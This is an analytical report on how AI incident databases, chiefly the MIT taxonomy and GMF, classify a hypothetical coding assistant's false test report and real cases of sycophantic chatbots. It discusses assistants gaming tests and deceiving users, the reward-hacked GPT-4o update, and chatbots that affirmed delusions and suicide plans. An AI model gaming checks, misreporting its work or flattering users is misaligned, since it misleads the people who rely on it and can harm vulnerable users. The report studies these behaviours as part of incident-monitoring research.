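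Open tagging would let a coder add "Meeting a Deadline" as a further goal. This would damage the workflow, because the coder uses the goal to find comparable incidents. A search for that label might return incidents involving a delivery robot and a trading program, from which the coder would learn little about a coding assistant. The workflow also depends on goals being easy to establish from the reports, and a concealed objective is about the hardest kind to establish.

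Coders don't seem to have recorded any suspected hidden objectives, at least not in the field for potential goals, where one would most expect them. The AIID's page lists three values for that field, with one incident each: code generation, voice generation and image tagging. None of these is an objective that a system pursued against its deployer's wishes. The page prints up to five values per field, so the list is apparently complete.

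### Whether a failure label could fill the gap

Failure labels are more likely to capture such behaviour. Pittaras and McGregor define failure causes as technical faults that may lie in a system's design, engineering, specifications or construction. If the assistant's developers trained it on approval ratings that were higher for cheerful reports than for honest ones, that was a fault in the specification, and a label such as "Misspecified Objective" would describe it.

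This label would be most useful for distinguishing a badly chosen training measure from lack of ability, but less so for distinguishing flattery, gaming and deception, because the same faulty measure could lead to any of them. A model rewarded for approval might learn to agree with users, rewrite tests or hide bad news. Deception and test gaming are behaviours, and a failure cause is supposed to be the reason for them. Coders who wanted to count cases of deception would need to label the behaviour as well as its cause.

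It is unclear whether GMF already has a label for gaming, misspecified objectives, capability control or deception, because the AIID's page for the taxonomy doesn't give the full list of failure labels. None of the common labels has a name that suggests any of these four subjects, but a rarer one could. Based on the counts, a failure label outside the top five can be a known cause in at most 36 incidents and a potential cause in at most 15.

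The downloadable snapshot of the database should settle the question, but checking it requires reading the labels' descriptions and some of the incidents, because label names can mislead. A label containing "gaming" might cover people who manipulate a ranking algorithm rather than models that cheat on tests. "Capability control" might refer to a developer's failure to limit a system, which could precede an accident as easily as a deliberate evasion.

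### The label for a chatbot that lies or flatters

"Misinformation Generation Hazard" is the common label that a lying chatbot would most probably receive, as would a flattering one if its praise included false statements. The label describes the system's output, so it could apply to a false answer with any cause, whereas "Limited Dataset" and "Underfitting" are possible causes of a false answer.

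If the programmer relied on a false report and the shop then charged customers twice, a coder could justifiably mark misinformation as "known". The coder would be almost certain that the false report contributed to the harm, but might not know whether the assistant had lied. The 36 incidents marked "known" therefore can't be taken as confirmed cases of deception, though some may have involved it.

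Two other common labels could cause confusion in the billing case. The first is "Lack of Transparency". Pittaras and McGregor use it for a model whose workings prevent people from diagnosing a fault, but a coder might mistakenly apply it to an assistant that hid the failed tests. An opaque model can still be honest, so the 42 incidents with this label don't show how often models concealed something.

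The label "Generalization Failure" could hide test gaming. If an AI assistant writes billing code that works only on the tests' sample invoices, the code will pass all forty tests and then fail on real customers. That failure looks like the work of a system that handles unfamiliar cases badly, even though the assistant might have been able to write correct code. Someone coding the incident from only the newspaper's account of the double charges would have little reason to suspect test gaming, but an audit of the code would probably reveal it at once.

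Flattery may also fall outside GMF altogether. Paeth and colleagues point out that the taxonomy covers technical failures, while the AIID includes harm from systems that worked as intended, such as a deepfake generator used by a propagandist. They suggest that coders need not apply GMF to such incidents. If a company trains a chatbot to please its users and it does, one coder could see a working product with harmful effects and leave it out, while another could see a badly designed training measure and code it as a failure. The second view seems better if the company also wanted accurate answers. Still, an entry on flattery may lack GMF labels because a coder thought it out of scope, and the missing labels wouldn't show whether that was the reason.

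Paeth and colleagues note that during a long-running incident a system may go through several versions, each with its own methods and faults. If someone talks to a chatbot for months and its developer updates it halfway through, the incident might involve an early version that made honest mistakes and a later one that flattered the user. The failure labels would cover both, and only the comments could show which version had which fault.

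### How far the coding has got

Researchers and engineers with doctoral-level expertise coded 41 incidents for the first version of GMF. Pittaras and McGregor planned to extend it to the whole database with the help of volunteers and better software. By 2024 it covered 188 incidents.

Progress since then appears to have been slow or to have stopped. On the AI Incident Database's GMF page, every common value listed in both November 2025 and July 2026 had the same count both times, although editors kept adding incidents to the database. New codes for rarer labels could have gone unnoticed, but coding more chatbot incidents would probably have raised the "Chatbot" count, which stayed at 18.

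The page doesn't list dates for the coded incidents, so it doesn't show which is newest. One entry that names GMF is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 129*, a March 2021 incident involving Facebook's automated moderation tools. The most common labels also suggest older systems. Visual object detection is the most common known technology, with 74 incidents, followed by image segmentation with 50 and convolutional neural networks, a standard tool for analysing images, with 47.

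Given these figures, coders had few chances to record the behaviour in the billing case. Even if GMF has an excellent label for flattery or deception, they could have applied it to only 18 incidents with the known goal "Chatbot". Coding assistants are even rarer. "Code Generation" is a potential goal in one incident and, since it is not among the five most common known goals, a known goal in at most 15.

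The shortage matters in practice because in 2024 GMF powered the AIID's "Risk Checklists", which let users look up past incidents by goal, method and failure. A team about to release a coding assistant would have found few precedents there. A short list of failures under "Code Generation" might have reassured the team, even though the list was probably short because hardly anyone had coded such incidents.

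## Risk type and intent: the MIT taxonomy

The MIT taxonomy covers 988 incidents, far more than GMF, and one of its categories names both reward hacking and deception. It is therefore a reasonable place to start counting the behaviours in the billing case.

The MIT taxonomy was first made to classify risks people had warned about, rather than incidents that had happened. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) created *The AI Risk Repository* to reconcile overlapping lists of AI risks published by other groups, and its March 2026 edition draws 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The team revised two existing taxonomies until they fitted the collected risks. The resulting Causal Taxonomy records which entity caused a risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The Domain Taxonomy has seven domains, which are divided into 23 subdomains in the AIID's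 version.

A warning about AI usually states what would cause the harm, so a coder can immediately classify a claim that AI may deceive its developers to gain power. A news report starts from the harm, and the cause may be unknown. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) list this mismatch between forward-looking categories and records of real events as an unsolved problem in the field. They also ask whether incident categories can avoid overlapping without becoming too coarse to be informative.

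### Subdomains that could hold the false report

Slattery and colleagues describe the Domain Taxonomy as sorting risks by their effects. That description fits domains such as privacy and discrimination, which cover things that happen to people, but domain 7, on AI system safety, failures and limitations, mostly covers reasons why a system might do harm. A coder could therefore classify the billing assistant's false report as misinformation, based on its effect, or place it in domain 7, based on its cause. Each incident gets only one subdomain, so the code may depend on whether the journalists wrote about the effect or the cause.

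| Subdomain | Versions of the billing case it could hold | Incidents, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Test gaming, strategic deception, and flattery if the coder traces it to training | At most 8, together with 7.2, 7.4 and 7.5 |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | None, unless the assistant could do mass harm | Within the same 8 |
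| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | All | 253 |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | Ordinary error and flattery; deception if the coder overlooks one word | 105 |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | None, because no person used the assistant to cheat anyone | 193 |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | All, because the programmer trusted the report | At most 40 |

The upper limits are calculated from the totals on the AI Incident Database's MIT page. For example, the limit for 5.1 is 40 because the five most common domains account for 948 of the 988 incidents, which leaves 40 for domains 5 and 6 together.

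Subdomain 7.1 is the best match for gaming and deception. Its definition presents reward hacking as one way people may introduce misaligned behaviour during development, and deception as a capability the system may then use to reach its goals. Both fall under the same code, so anyone who counted 7.1 incidents as lies would include an assistant that rewrote the six failing tests and openly reported it. The subdomain is better at excluding ordinary errors. An assistant that runs the tests in the wrong folder acts against the shop's wishes, which satisfies the opening words of the definition, but it doesn't meet the title's requirement that the system pursue a goal of its own.

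The definition of 7.2 also lists deception first among dangerous capabilities. However, the subdomain is about capabilities that raise a system's potential for mass harm, and a false report about an online shop's tests does not indicate such a capability. The subdomain also applies whether or not the system has used the capability. A laboratory finding that a model is unusually good at deceiving people would fit 7.2 well, but AIID editors would ordinarily treat it as a hazard and not create an incident.

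Almost any failure can go into subdomain 7.3. The definition covers systems that fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions, which is true of the assistant in every version. It also mentions areas that require moral reasoning, so a coder could defend putting a lie there by arguing that the assistant reasoned badly about honesty. Subdomain 7.3 is the most common on the AIID, with 253 incidents.

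The definition of 3.1 covers systems that "inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information". On a strict reading, "inadvertently" excludes the assistant that lied to meet its deadline but includes the one that looked in the wrong folder. CSETv1 has no field for this distinction. A coder with a headline about a deceptive chatbot could still easily choose 3.1 because the definition contains the words "deceptive information". Flattery probably belongs in 3.1 too, if it is a habit left over from training rather than a pursuit of approval, and 3.1 would then group it with ordinary error.

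The wording of 4.3 is the most likely to mislead. Its definition includes cheating, fraud, blackmail and the manipulation of beliefs, terms a journalist might also use for a model that lied or gamed a test. But 4.3 is for cases where the person using the AI does these things, so it covers a student who hands in a chatbot's essay but not a model that copies the answer key to its own evaluation.

Finally, 5.1 is mainly about the user. The programmer trusted the assistant and installed the code without rerunning the tests, which is true whether the assistant's report was mistaken, sycophantic or deceptive.

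### Where flattery would go

None of the 23 definitions contains the word "sycophancy" or "flattery", or describes a system that agrees with its user at the expense of accuracy. The MIT taxonomy therefore lacks a category for this behaviour, rather than having one that is unused.

The closest description of sycophancy is in 3.2, on the pollution of the information ecosystem. It covers highly personalised misinformation that traps people in "filter bubbles", where they see only what matches their existing beliefs. A chatbot that endorses every theory its user brings could be said to create a filter bubble for that user. But the rest of the definition concerns shared reality, social cohesion and political processes, which is a poor fit for a case such as a chatbot praising a man's business plan. Coders seem either to have agreed or never to have considered 3.2 for such cases. Domain 3 has 109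 incidents, and 105 of them are in 3.1, so at most four can be in 3.2.

Other subdomains would each cover some of the consequences. If a chatbot encourages a user to hurt himself, 1.2 fits, because its definition of toxic content includes advice and encouragement to act. If the user becomes emotionally dependent on the chatbot, 5.1 fits. A coder who knows that the developer trained the model on approval ratings could defend choosing 7.1, and a coder who knows only that the answers were wrong could defend 3.1 or 7.3.

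A researcher looking for flattery would therefore have to read six subdomains in four domains. Most of the incidents there would involve something else, because subdomain 1.2 also includes hate speech and pornography, and 7.3 includes every kind of breakdown. An increase in flattery could also go unnoticed, because the extra incidents would be spread across several totals that also change for other reasons.

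### Whose intention the Intent field records

The MIT taxonomy's Intent field has three values: intentional, unintentional and other. A coder chooses "intentional" if the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, but the definition doesn't specify whose goal.

The AIID's example is an AI that someone intentionally programmed to act deceptively or to exhibit bias, so the intent is the programmer's. If coders follow this example, they would label the lying assistant's case "unintentional", because neither its developer nor the shop wanted it to lie. CSETv1 and Hoffmann also count only human intent.

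The Entity field suggests another reading. It records whether the main cause was a human, an AI or something else, and if the answer is "AI", the goal in the next question could be the AI's. At least one record fits this reading. PromptRiskDB, a third-party site with copies of MIT's risk records, has a passage about AI seeking power and trying to seize control from humans, coded 7.1, "AI" and "Intentional". In that passage nobody programmed the outcome, so the intention can only be the system's. But another passage, on goal-related failures, including assistants that don't benefit their users as expected, is coded 7.1, "AI" and "Other". Both records come from a copy, so anyone relying on them should check MIT's own database. They suggest that the coding of intent is unsettled even for risks that a document describes outright.

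It is also unclear which outcome the coder should consider. In the deception version of the billing case, the assistant expected the programmer to believe the report. It had no reason to expect the double charges that made the event an incident.

| What the coder asks | Ordinary error | Flattery | Test gaming | Strategic deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a person expect the harm? | Unintentional | Unintentional, unless the developer knew of the habit | Unintentional | Unintentional |
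| Did the assistant expect the false belief, or the unearned pass? | Unintentional | Debatable | Intentional | Intentional |
| Did the assistant expect the double charges? | Unintentional | Unintentional | Unintentional | Unintentional |

Only the question in the middle row separates gaming and deception from error, and those two get the same code. Answering it requires the evidence that news reports are least likely to contain.

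The Entity field has a similar problem with flattery. A coder could choose "AI" because the chatbot wrote the flattering answer, or "Human" because its developers chose a training measure that rewarded flattery. A third option is "Other", which Slattery and colleagues use for risks that arise from the interaction between people and AI. Flattery fits that definition because the answer depends on what the user hopes to hear. The AIID's definition of "Other" doesn't mention interaction, so a coder who relied on it would probably choose "AI".

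Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the Causal Taxonomy is a simplification, since many risks come from human decisions and system behaviour together. They put 21% of the coded risks under "Other". In the AI Incident Database, "Other" accounts for 8 of 988 incidents in the Entity field and 12 in the Intent field, or about 1% in each. CSETv0's human annotators, working on the same database, marked intent as unclear in about a quarter of their incidents. The three sets of material differ, so these figures don't measure anyone's error rate. Still, news reports are often vague about causes and seem unlikely to establish intent in 99% of incidents. A language model given three options, one of which amounts to "unclear", may tend to choose one of the other two.

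### At most eight incidents

In the July 2026 counts, domain 7 has 261 incidents and subdomain 7.3 has 253. If the domain and subdomain codes agree with each other, the other eight incidents fall under 7.1, 7.2, 7.4 (lack of transparency) or 7.5 (the welfare of AI systems). A single request to the language model produces both codes, so they should usually agree, though nothing on the page guarantees it.

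Subdomain 7.1 could thus have between zero and eight incidents, less than 1% of the total. The category exists and the tool has coded these 988 incidents, so a missing category or a lack of coding can't explain the low number. AI systems that pursue their own goals may be rare among the events the AIID records, particularly as its editors exclude most laboratory findings. The reports may have lacked the evidence to support 7.1. Or the model may assign 7.3 whenever something has gone wrong and no person was obviously to blame. The totals alone don't show which of these explanations apply.

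Some candidates for 7.1 may also be among the incidents that still have no MIT code. An August 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database's page has the same counts as the July copy, so this backlog had not begun to shrink. It probably includes events involving newer and more autonomous agents, since Atherton counts 148 new incident numbers between May and July 2026.

The backlog probably isn't the main reason for the low number, however. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which codes the database separately, shows incidents from 2015 to 2025 across 24 subdomains, and it also places the "overwhelming majority" of domain 7 incidents in 7.3.

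A copy of the AI Incident Database's page stored in November 2025 had 270 incidents in domain 7, 252 of them in subdomain 7.3. That left 18 outside that subdomain, and by July 2026 there were eight. Over the same period, the five most common domains grew from 789 incidents to 948. Adding new incidents can't make a total fall, so at least nine incidents must have left domain 7 through recoding or removal.

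This could have several causes. A newer model, or the same model with revised instructions, may have moved incidents from 7.1 to 7.3 or to another domain. Editors may have retired duplicates. Or someone may have corrected mismatches in the older codes, such as an incident with domain 7 but a subdomain from domain 3, in which case part of the 18 was never in 7.1. A researcher who plotted these totals over time might conclude that AI systems had become less inclined to pursue their own goals, when only the coding had changed.

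### The 127 intentional incidents attributed to AI

At least 127 incidents are coded as both "AI" in the Entity field and "Intentional" in the Intent field, and the number could be as high as 416. The values in each field add up to 988, so each incident has one value per field. The Intent field has 416 incidents under "Intentional", and the Entity field has 281 under "Human" and 8 under "Other". Even if all 289 incidents under "Human" and "Other" were intentional, the other 127 intentional incidents would have to be under "AI".

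At most eight of the 127 incidents are in the four subdomains that include 7.1, so at least 119 must be elsewhere in the taxonomy, under fraud, discrimination, privacy or some other heading. This rules out AI systems causing harm on purpose as a general explanation for the 127, although that is the literal meaning of the intent code.

The AIID's page gives a total for each field but not for combinations of fields, so we can only infer what the 127 are. One clue is that the definition of Entity includes a system "generating harmful content" among its examples of risks attributed to AI. When a scammer uses software to clone a voice for a fraud, the software generates the harmful content, but the scammer intends the harm. A coder who applied the two definitions separately could therefore enter "AI" and "Intentional" without believing that the software intended anything.

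Systems that do what their owners want are another likely source. Domain 4, on malicious actors, has 283 incidents. Even if all of them were intentional, at least 133 intentional incidents must come from other domains. A police force that buys face-recognition software to track protesters expects that result, so a coder could reasonably call the outcome intentional and name the AI as its cause.

The tracker's figures fit this explanation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that about half of all incidents have the "intentional" tag and that the most common purpose of the systems involved is generating deepfake videos. An earlier version of its *AI Incident Tracker* attributed 57% of the risks reported in 2025 to malicious actors, compared with 35% across the full dataset. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of intentional incidents and the share involving fraud, scams and manipulation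 have both been rising. The rise in "intentional" codes is therefore at least partly a rise in fraud, and is little evidence of the motives of AI systems.

The most precise search for strategic deception that the MIT taxonomy allows combines the codes "AI", "Intentional" and 7.1, and it would return at most eight incidents. Those results would also include test gaming, and the search would miss any lie that the tool had filed under 7.3.

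### How the machine chooses a code

In Mylius's tool, the language model rates severity from a structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to misclassification. But it chooses the subdomain, entity and intent from the reports themselves, including their commentary. This matters for deception because a columnist's claim that a chatbot lied, or a company spokesman's description of the same event as a glitch, could affect whether the model chooses 7.1 or 7.3.

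The tool also gives each incident a confidence rating, based on whether the reports contained enough information, but this rating is not among the five fields on the AIID's MIT page. Even if it were, a rating for the whole incident wouldn't show which code was in doubt. For example, the reports might make clear that a chatbot gave false information after deployment, but not why. GMF's marks are more useful here because each applies to a single label.

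In June 2026 the MIT AI Incident Tracker published a pilot study of how well language models do this work. The team picked 10 incidents from the AIID, one from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common (discrimination, malicious actors and system failures). Two reviewers independently coded them from the raw reports, using the same instructions as the models and no outside information. They then discussed their differences and agreed on an answer for each rating.

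Eight models coded the same incidents, including Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time. Each had to choose a single category in each taxonomy, and the team compared their answers with the consensus. The yardstick was how often the two reviewers had agreed with each other before their discussion. The results varied by taxonomy:

- On the Causal Taxonomy, which covers entity, intent and timing, every model comfortably beat the human yardstick.
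- On the seven domains, most models were close to it, and only Gemini 3 Flash Preview was clearly above.
- On the subdomains, the models that fell short did so by about 10 percentage points, which is one incident out of ten.
- On the risk levels of the EU's AI Act, where the human agreement score was a moderate 0.56, four of the eight models did worse than chance.

The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning about the AI Act ratings and suggest clarifications to the instructions. With all five clarifications included, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human yardstick on every taxonomy. The team tested it on the same 10 incidents they had used to revise the instructions, so the result partly measures how well the new wording fits those incidents. They recognise this problem and plan to keep a separate set of incidents for the next study.

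The pilot also measured how often a model gave the same answer when it coded an incident three times. Opus 4.6 did so 94% of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5, the least consistent model, did so 69% of the time. Because the count for 7.1 is only eight, it could double or halve between runs if a model coded a few of the same incidents differently.

The strong result on the Causal Taxonomy is limited evidence of agreement on intent, because the score pools 30 ratings across entity, intent and timing. Timing is easy to code. Of the 988 incidents on the AIID, 958 are "post-deployment", so a model that always gave that answer would agree with the existing codes 97% of the time. Good scores on timing could therefore hide disagreements about intent. Two coders could also agree on "intentional" when one meant the swindler's intent and the other meant the software's.

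The sample is too small to show whether the models distinguish 7.1 from 7.3, because it included only two domain 7 incidents. If the team drew them at random from the 261 domain 7 incidents in the AIID's counts, the chance that both were in 7.3 was at least 94%, so the study probably contained no 7.1 incident. Even with one incident of each kind, two correct answers could easily be luck. A model that assigned 7.3 to every domain 7 incident would match at least 253 of the 261 existing codes, so high overall agreement is possible even if a model never identifies a 7.1 incident.

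MIT's web pages differ on how much validation the tool has had. The MIT AI Risk Initiative claims that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and promises an article about this. According to another of the MIT AI Incident Tracker's pages, a systematic validation study is not yet complete. The pilot gives some support to the claim for the broad domains, but very little for deception or gaming.

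Other groups have also had language models code incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) had a model decide whether incidents matched each of two topics: injuries involving autonomous vehicles, and AI chatbots. On a scale similar to the pilot's, the model's average agreement with human raters was 0.69 for the vehicle topic and 0.81 for chatbots, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 among the humans themselves. The study used few raters and a single run of one model, and it calls the comparison a "sanity-check". It is also much easier to judge whether an incident involves a chatbot than what the chatbot was trying to do.

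*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) tried to reduce inconsistency by having a model classify each AIID incident three times and keeping the categories that appeared at least twice. This removes some random variation, but a model that misclassifies a lie as a malfunction may well do so all three times. The model also worked from the AIID's short descriptions, so it had even less evidence of intent than Mylius's tool. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from the news, allows several of MIT's domain tags on one incident, so a coder could record a false statement together with its suspected cause. But it offers only two values for intent, so a coder who can't tell whether a system meant to deceive has to guess.

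A proper test of 7.1 would need incidents in which reviewers with good evidence agree that a system pursued its own goal, mixed with breakdowns that look similar from outside. Thirty incidents of the first kind would be a start, although a model that classified all thirty correctly could still have an error rate of about 10% on such incidents. The AIID has at most eight incidents coded 7.1, so reviewers would have to look for more among the 253 coded 7.3. If the tool should have coded one in twenty of those as 7.1, that would add about 13 incidents, more than 7.1 contains now.

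## Flattery: the codes given to entries on sycophantic chatbots

One explanation for the false report in the billing case was that the assistant's developers had trained it on approval ratings, which favoured cheerful answers. Something similar happened in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

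OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. Staff finished releasing the update on 25 April. Two days later they could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. On 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by scoring their answers with several "reward signals" and adjusting the models to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised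 to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight.

OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before launch. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI released it. A trial that measures how much users like a model tends to favour flattery, so this one was a poor check on a training signal with the same bias.

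Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) classes the episode as reward hacking. That seems right if OpenAI's explanation is correct, because the ratings were meant to measure whether answers helped people, and the model raised them by pleasing people instead. Subdomain 7.1 of the MIT taxonomy explicitly mentions reward hacking, so an AIID entry on the update would be an unusually well-documented candidate for that code.

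### An update without an entry

No incident that the AIID added between April and October 2025 is about the update. Atherton's published lists of new entries for those months cover incidents 1008 to 1253, and none of the 246 titles mentions it. Editors may have added an entry about it later under a higher number, as they often do with older events.

The episode does appear in the database as background. Editors filed a *New York Times* article, "What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality", under two incidents about users in crisis. The article opens by describing a company that adjusted its product and inadvertently destabilised some people's minds. A search of the reports' text might find the episode, but a search by code would not, because the episode has no entry of its own.

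The update would have passed most of the editors' checks, since it was a specific event with an identifiable system and the developer admitted the fault. It is less clear whether it caused harm. Georgetown Law collected users' accounts from those days, including one in which a user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth so clearly. This could be near harm or worse if the user was ill, but only a hazard if the user was testing the model.

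However, the database sometimes includes events whose harm is doubtful. Atherton lists incident 1173, in which Google's Gemini repeatedly produced text berating itself because of an apparent bug. It is hard to see why that event belongs in the database if the GPT-4o update doesn't. The update may be missing only because staff time is limited, which Atherton gives as one reason events enter the database late.

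### Six entries on chatbots that allegedly agreed

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has entries on chatbots that allegedly affirmed delusions or suicidal plans. *Incident 1106* combines several users' cases from March to June 2025, and *Incident 1253* covers OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of a mental health crisis. Four others, *Incident 1151*, *Incident 1192* (2025), *Incident 1204* and *Incident 1259* (2025), each centre on one ChatGPT user.

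| Incident and date of page copy | What the reports allege | Taxonomies applied | MIT subdomain | Entity | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1106, 23 August 2026 | Chatbots reinforced delusions in several users, with outcomes that included a death and psychiatric commitments | MIT, by machine | 5.1 | AI | Unintentional |
| 1151, 16 June 2026 | ChatGPT affirmed a man's theory of faster-than-light travel before manic episodes and a hospital stay | None | None | None | None |
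| 1192, 26 July 2026 | ChatGPT validated a 16-year-old's suicide attempts, gave information on methods and at times discouraged him from telling his family | MIT, by machine | 5.1 | AI | Unintentional |
| 1204, 4 August 2026 | ChatGPT affirmed a man's beliefs about surveillance and poisoning before a murder-suicide in which he and his mother died | MIT, by machine | 5.1 | AI | Unintentional |
| 1253, 9 July 2026 | Hundreds of thousands of users a week show signs of crisis; families blame ChatGPT for intensifying delusions | MIT, by machine | 5.1 | AI | Unintentional |
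| 1259, 29 November 2026 | ChatGPT encouraged a 23-year-old's suicide plans and offered emotional affirmation | MIT, by machine | 5.1 | AI | Unintentional |

The five coded entries have identical codes, including "post-deployment" for timing. A machine assigned all five sets, so the match doesn't show agreement between coders. None of the five has codes from CSETv1 or GMF. The lack of CSETv1 codes is unsurprising because annotation with that taxonomy stopped in 2024.

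Going by the definitions alone, flattery could fit any of six MIT subdomains. All five of these cases are coded 5.1, on overreliance and unsafe use, which had at most 40 incidents in July 2026. If that count included the five, they made up at least an eighth of the subdomain. A researcher looking for flattery with severe consequences could therefore read all of 5.1 in a few days and expect to find several cases. But the five aren't a random sample, and flattery with milder consequences may well be coded elsewhere.

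That researcher would miss incident 1151, which is perhaps the clearest case of flattery among the six. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report in the entry, Jacob Irwin asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his theory, and it told him that he had achieved the ability to bend time. Because he had asked for criticism, an instruction to be encouraging can't explain the praise. To prove sycophancy, one would still have to compare this answer with the one ChatGPT gives a sceptic who presents the same theory.

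When Irwin's mother later questioned ChatGPT, it reportedly replied that it had failed to provide grounding and had contributed to his escalation. This reply is weak evidence, because a model that tends to agree with its users would also tend to agree with a mother who blamed it.

In a blog roundup of new incidents, the AIID's editor, Atherton, used the word "sycophancy" for chatbots that mirror a user's worldview or emotional register to sustain engagement, and he cited incidents 1106 and 1151. None of the applied schemes has a category for this behaviour or a field where he could have recorded his explanation. Incident 1151 had not been coded at all in the copy from June 2026.

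The other codes give little information about the cause. Adam Raine's parents, whose lawsuit several reports in incident 1192 cover, allege that OpenAI's design choices nurtured dependency. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, they also allege that the company twice loosened ChatGPT's rules for discussing suicide in the year before Adam died. A coder who gave these claims more weight could have chosen "Human" for the entity. "Unintentional" is easier to defend, because a company can encourage dependence without wanting a user to die, but an ordinary error would get the same code.

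The April update can't fully explain these cases either. Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the update. Zane Shamblin, the subject of incident 1259, died in July, and the deaths in incident 1204 occurred in August, months after OpenAI had withdrawn it. If the allegations are right, ordinary versions of ChatGPT also tended to affirm dangerous beliefs, though users and journalists had less reason to call those versions sycophantic.

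### Flattery, severe harm or reliance

The machine could have assigned the five identical codes because of the flattery or because of the psychiatric crises and deaths that followed. Entries on fabrication, in which a chatbot makes something up but shows no sign of sycophancy, offer a comparison.

Incident 1099 concerns a written argument filed in *Ko v. Li* that allegedly cited AI-generated case law. In incident 1247, Meta AI reportedly linked the activist Robby Starbuck to the January 6th riot, and he sued for defamation. Atherton's roundups give the titles of both incidents but not their codes, so readers can judge where the two belong only from the definitions.

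The claims about Starbuck fit best under 3.1 (false or misleading information). They harmed him because they were false and other people could read them; he didn't rely on them himself. The court filing in *Ko v. Li* is harder to place. It contains false information, which suggests 3.1, but somebody trusted the chatbot enough to file its citations, which suggests 5.1. Coding the case as 5.1 would give an invented citation the same code as the affirmation of a delusion.

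An even better comparison would be a case with severe harm and no flattery. Incident 1166 looks suitable. ChatGPT reportedly suggested sodium bromide as a substitute for chloride, and the user was hospitalized with bromide poisoning. If the machine put that case in 5.1, flattery would not be needed to explain the code. If it chose 3.1 or 7.3, something about the conversations in the other five cases must have affected their code, though that might be emotional dependence rather than flattery.

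Incident 1253 has the same codes as 1204, where repeated affirmation is the central allegation, but the description of 1253 doesn't include a flattering answer. It covers users with signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal ideation or emotional dependence, and mentions the families' allegation that ChatGPT intensified delusions. The most likely explanation is that the machine assigned 5.1 because people had come to depend on a chatbot and were harmed as a result. Severity alone seems less likely, since 5.1 is defined by how people use a system, not by how badly they are hurt.

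This reading also explains why the machine didn't put incidents 1192 and 1259 in 1.2 (toxic content), although the families allege the kind of encouragement that 1.2 covers. Each incident could get only one code, and the code for dependence apparently took priority.

### Praise that harms nobody

Georgetown Law describes a response in which ChatGPT praised a business that would sell excrement on a stick. Suppose the man who proposed it enjoys the compliment and then forgets the idea. He has lost nothing measurable, but the response is still sycophantic because the praise is false and seems designed to please him.

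Editors would reject the case for lack of harm, so it would have no codes. If they accepted it, the codes would fit poorly. CSETv1 would record no tangible harm. A GMF coder could try "Misinformation Generation Hazard", although it is debatable whether calling a bad idea brilliant is misinformation or a poor opinion. In the MIT taxonomy, 5.1 would be hard to justify because the man neither relied on the praise nor became attached to the chatbot. That leaves 3.1 or 7.3, which would both also fit an ordinary error.

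If another man received the same praise, quit his job and put his savings into the business, his case could enter the database and would fit 5.1 well. The model gave both men the same answer, so the code differs only because of how the second man responded.

Another example from April 2025 is more worrying, even though there was no injury to report. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts, citing Bloomberg, how a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, including the line "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". It had no evident way to tell that the user was pretending, and someone who was really ill could have received the same answer. Because the user asked for affirmations, ChatGPT was partly following an instruction, and a coder would have to decide whether to call the response flattery at all.

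### Why a severe outcome usually comes first

The harm requirement explains much of this pattern, but not all of it, because the AIID has entries with fairly mild outcomes. In incident 1382, for example, Tencent's Yuanbao chatbot insulted a user who wanted help with code. Atherton, the editor, includes it in an informal group of nine chatbot incidents, along with the nearly opposite case of 1431, in which Gemini reportedly reinforced a man's delusions before his suicide.

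People whom a chatbot flatters have little reason to complain, while those it insults know at once that something has gone wrong and may report it. OpenAI had the same problem in its trial, where the people best placed to report the flattery were enjoying it. Users did object after the April release, probably because some of the praise was absurd. Georgetown Law reports experts' warnings that models may become better at flattery, and subtler praise would lead to fewer complaints.

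Deaths also create a public record, because families find chat logs, lawyers quote them in complaints and newspapers report the complaints. Incidents 1192, 1204 and 1259 all include reports of wrongful-death suits. Without a lawsuit or a hospital stay, few outsiders would read a user's conversation with ChatGPT. Atherton acknowledges that the AIID's record is limited by what becomes public, and that press coverage makes some kinds of harm look more urgent than others.

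Defenders of the AIID can reply that this is its proper scope. Chatbots may give millions of undeserved compliments a day, far more than editors could check, and entries on bad business ideas would make the entries on deaths hard to find. This is a good argument for leaving out the case of the man who had forgotten his idea by dinner.

As a result, the entries can't be used to measure how dangerous flattery is. Suppose one chatbot flatters a million users and another flatters a thousand, and one user of each comes to serious harm. Each chatbot gets one entry, although the second one's flattery was a thousand times as dangerous per user. To tell them apart, a researcher needs test results or company data on how often each model flatters.

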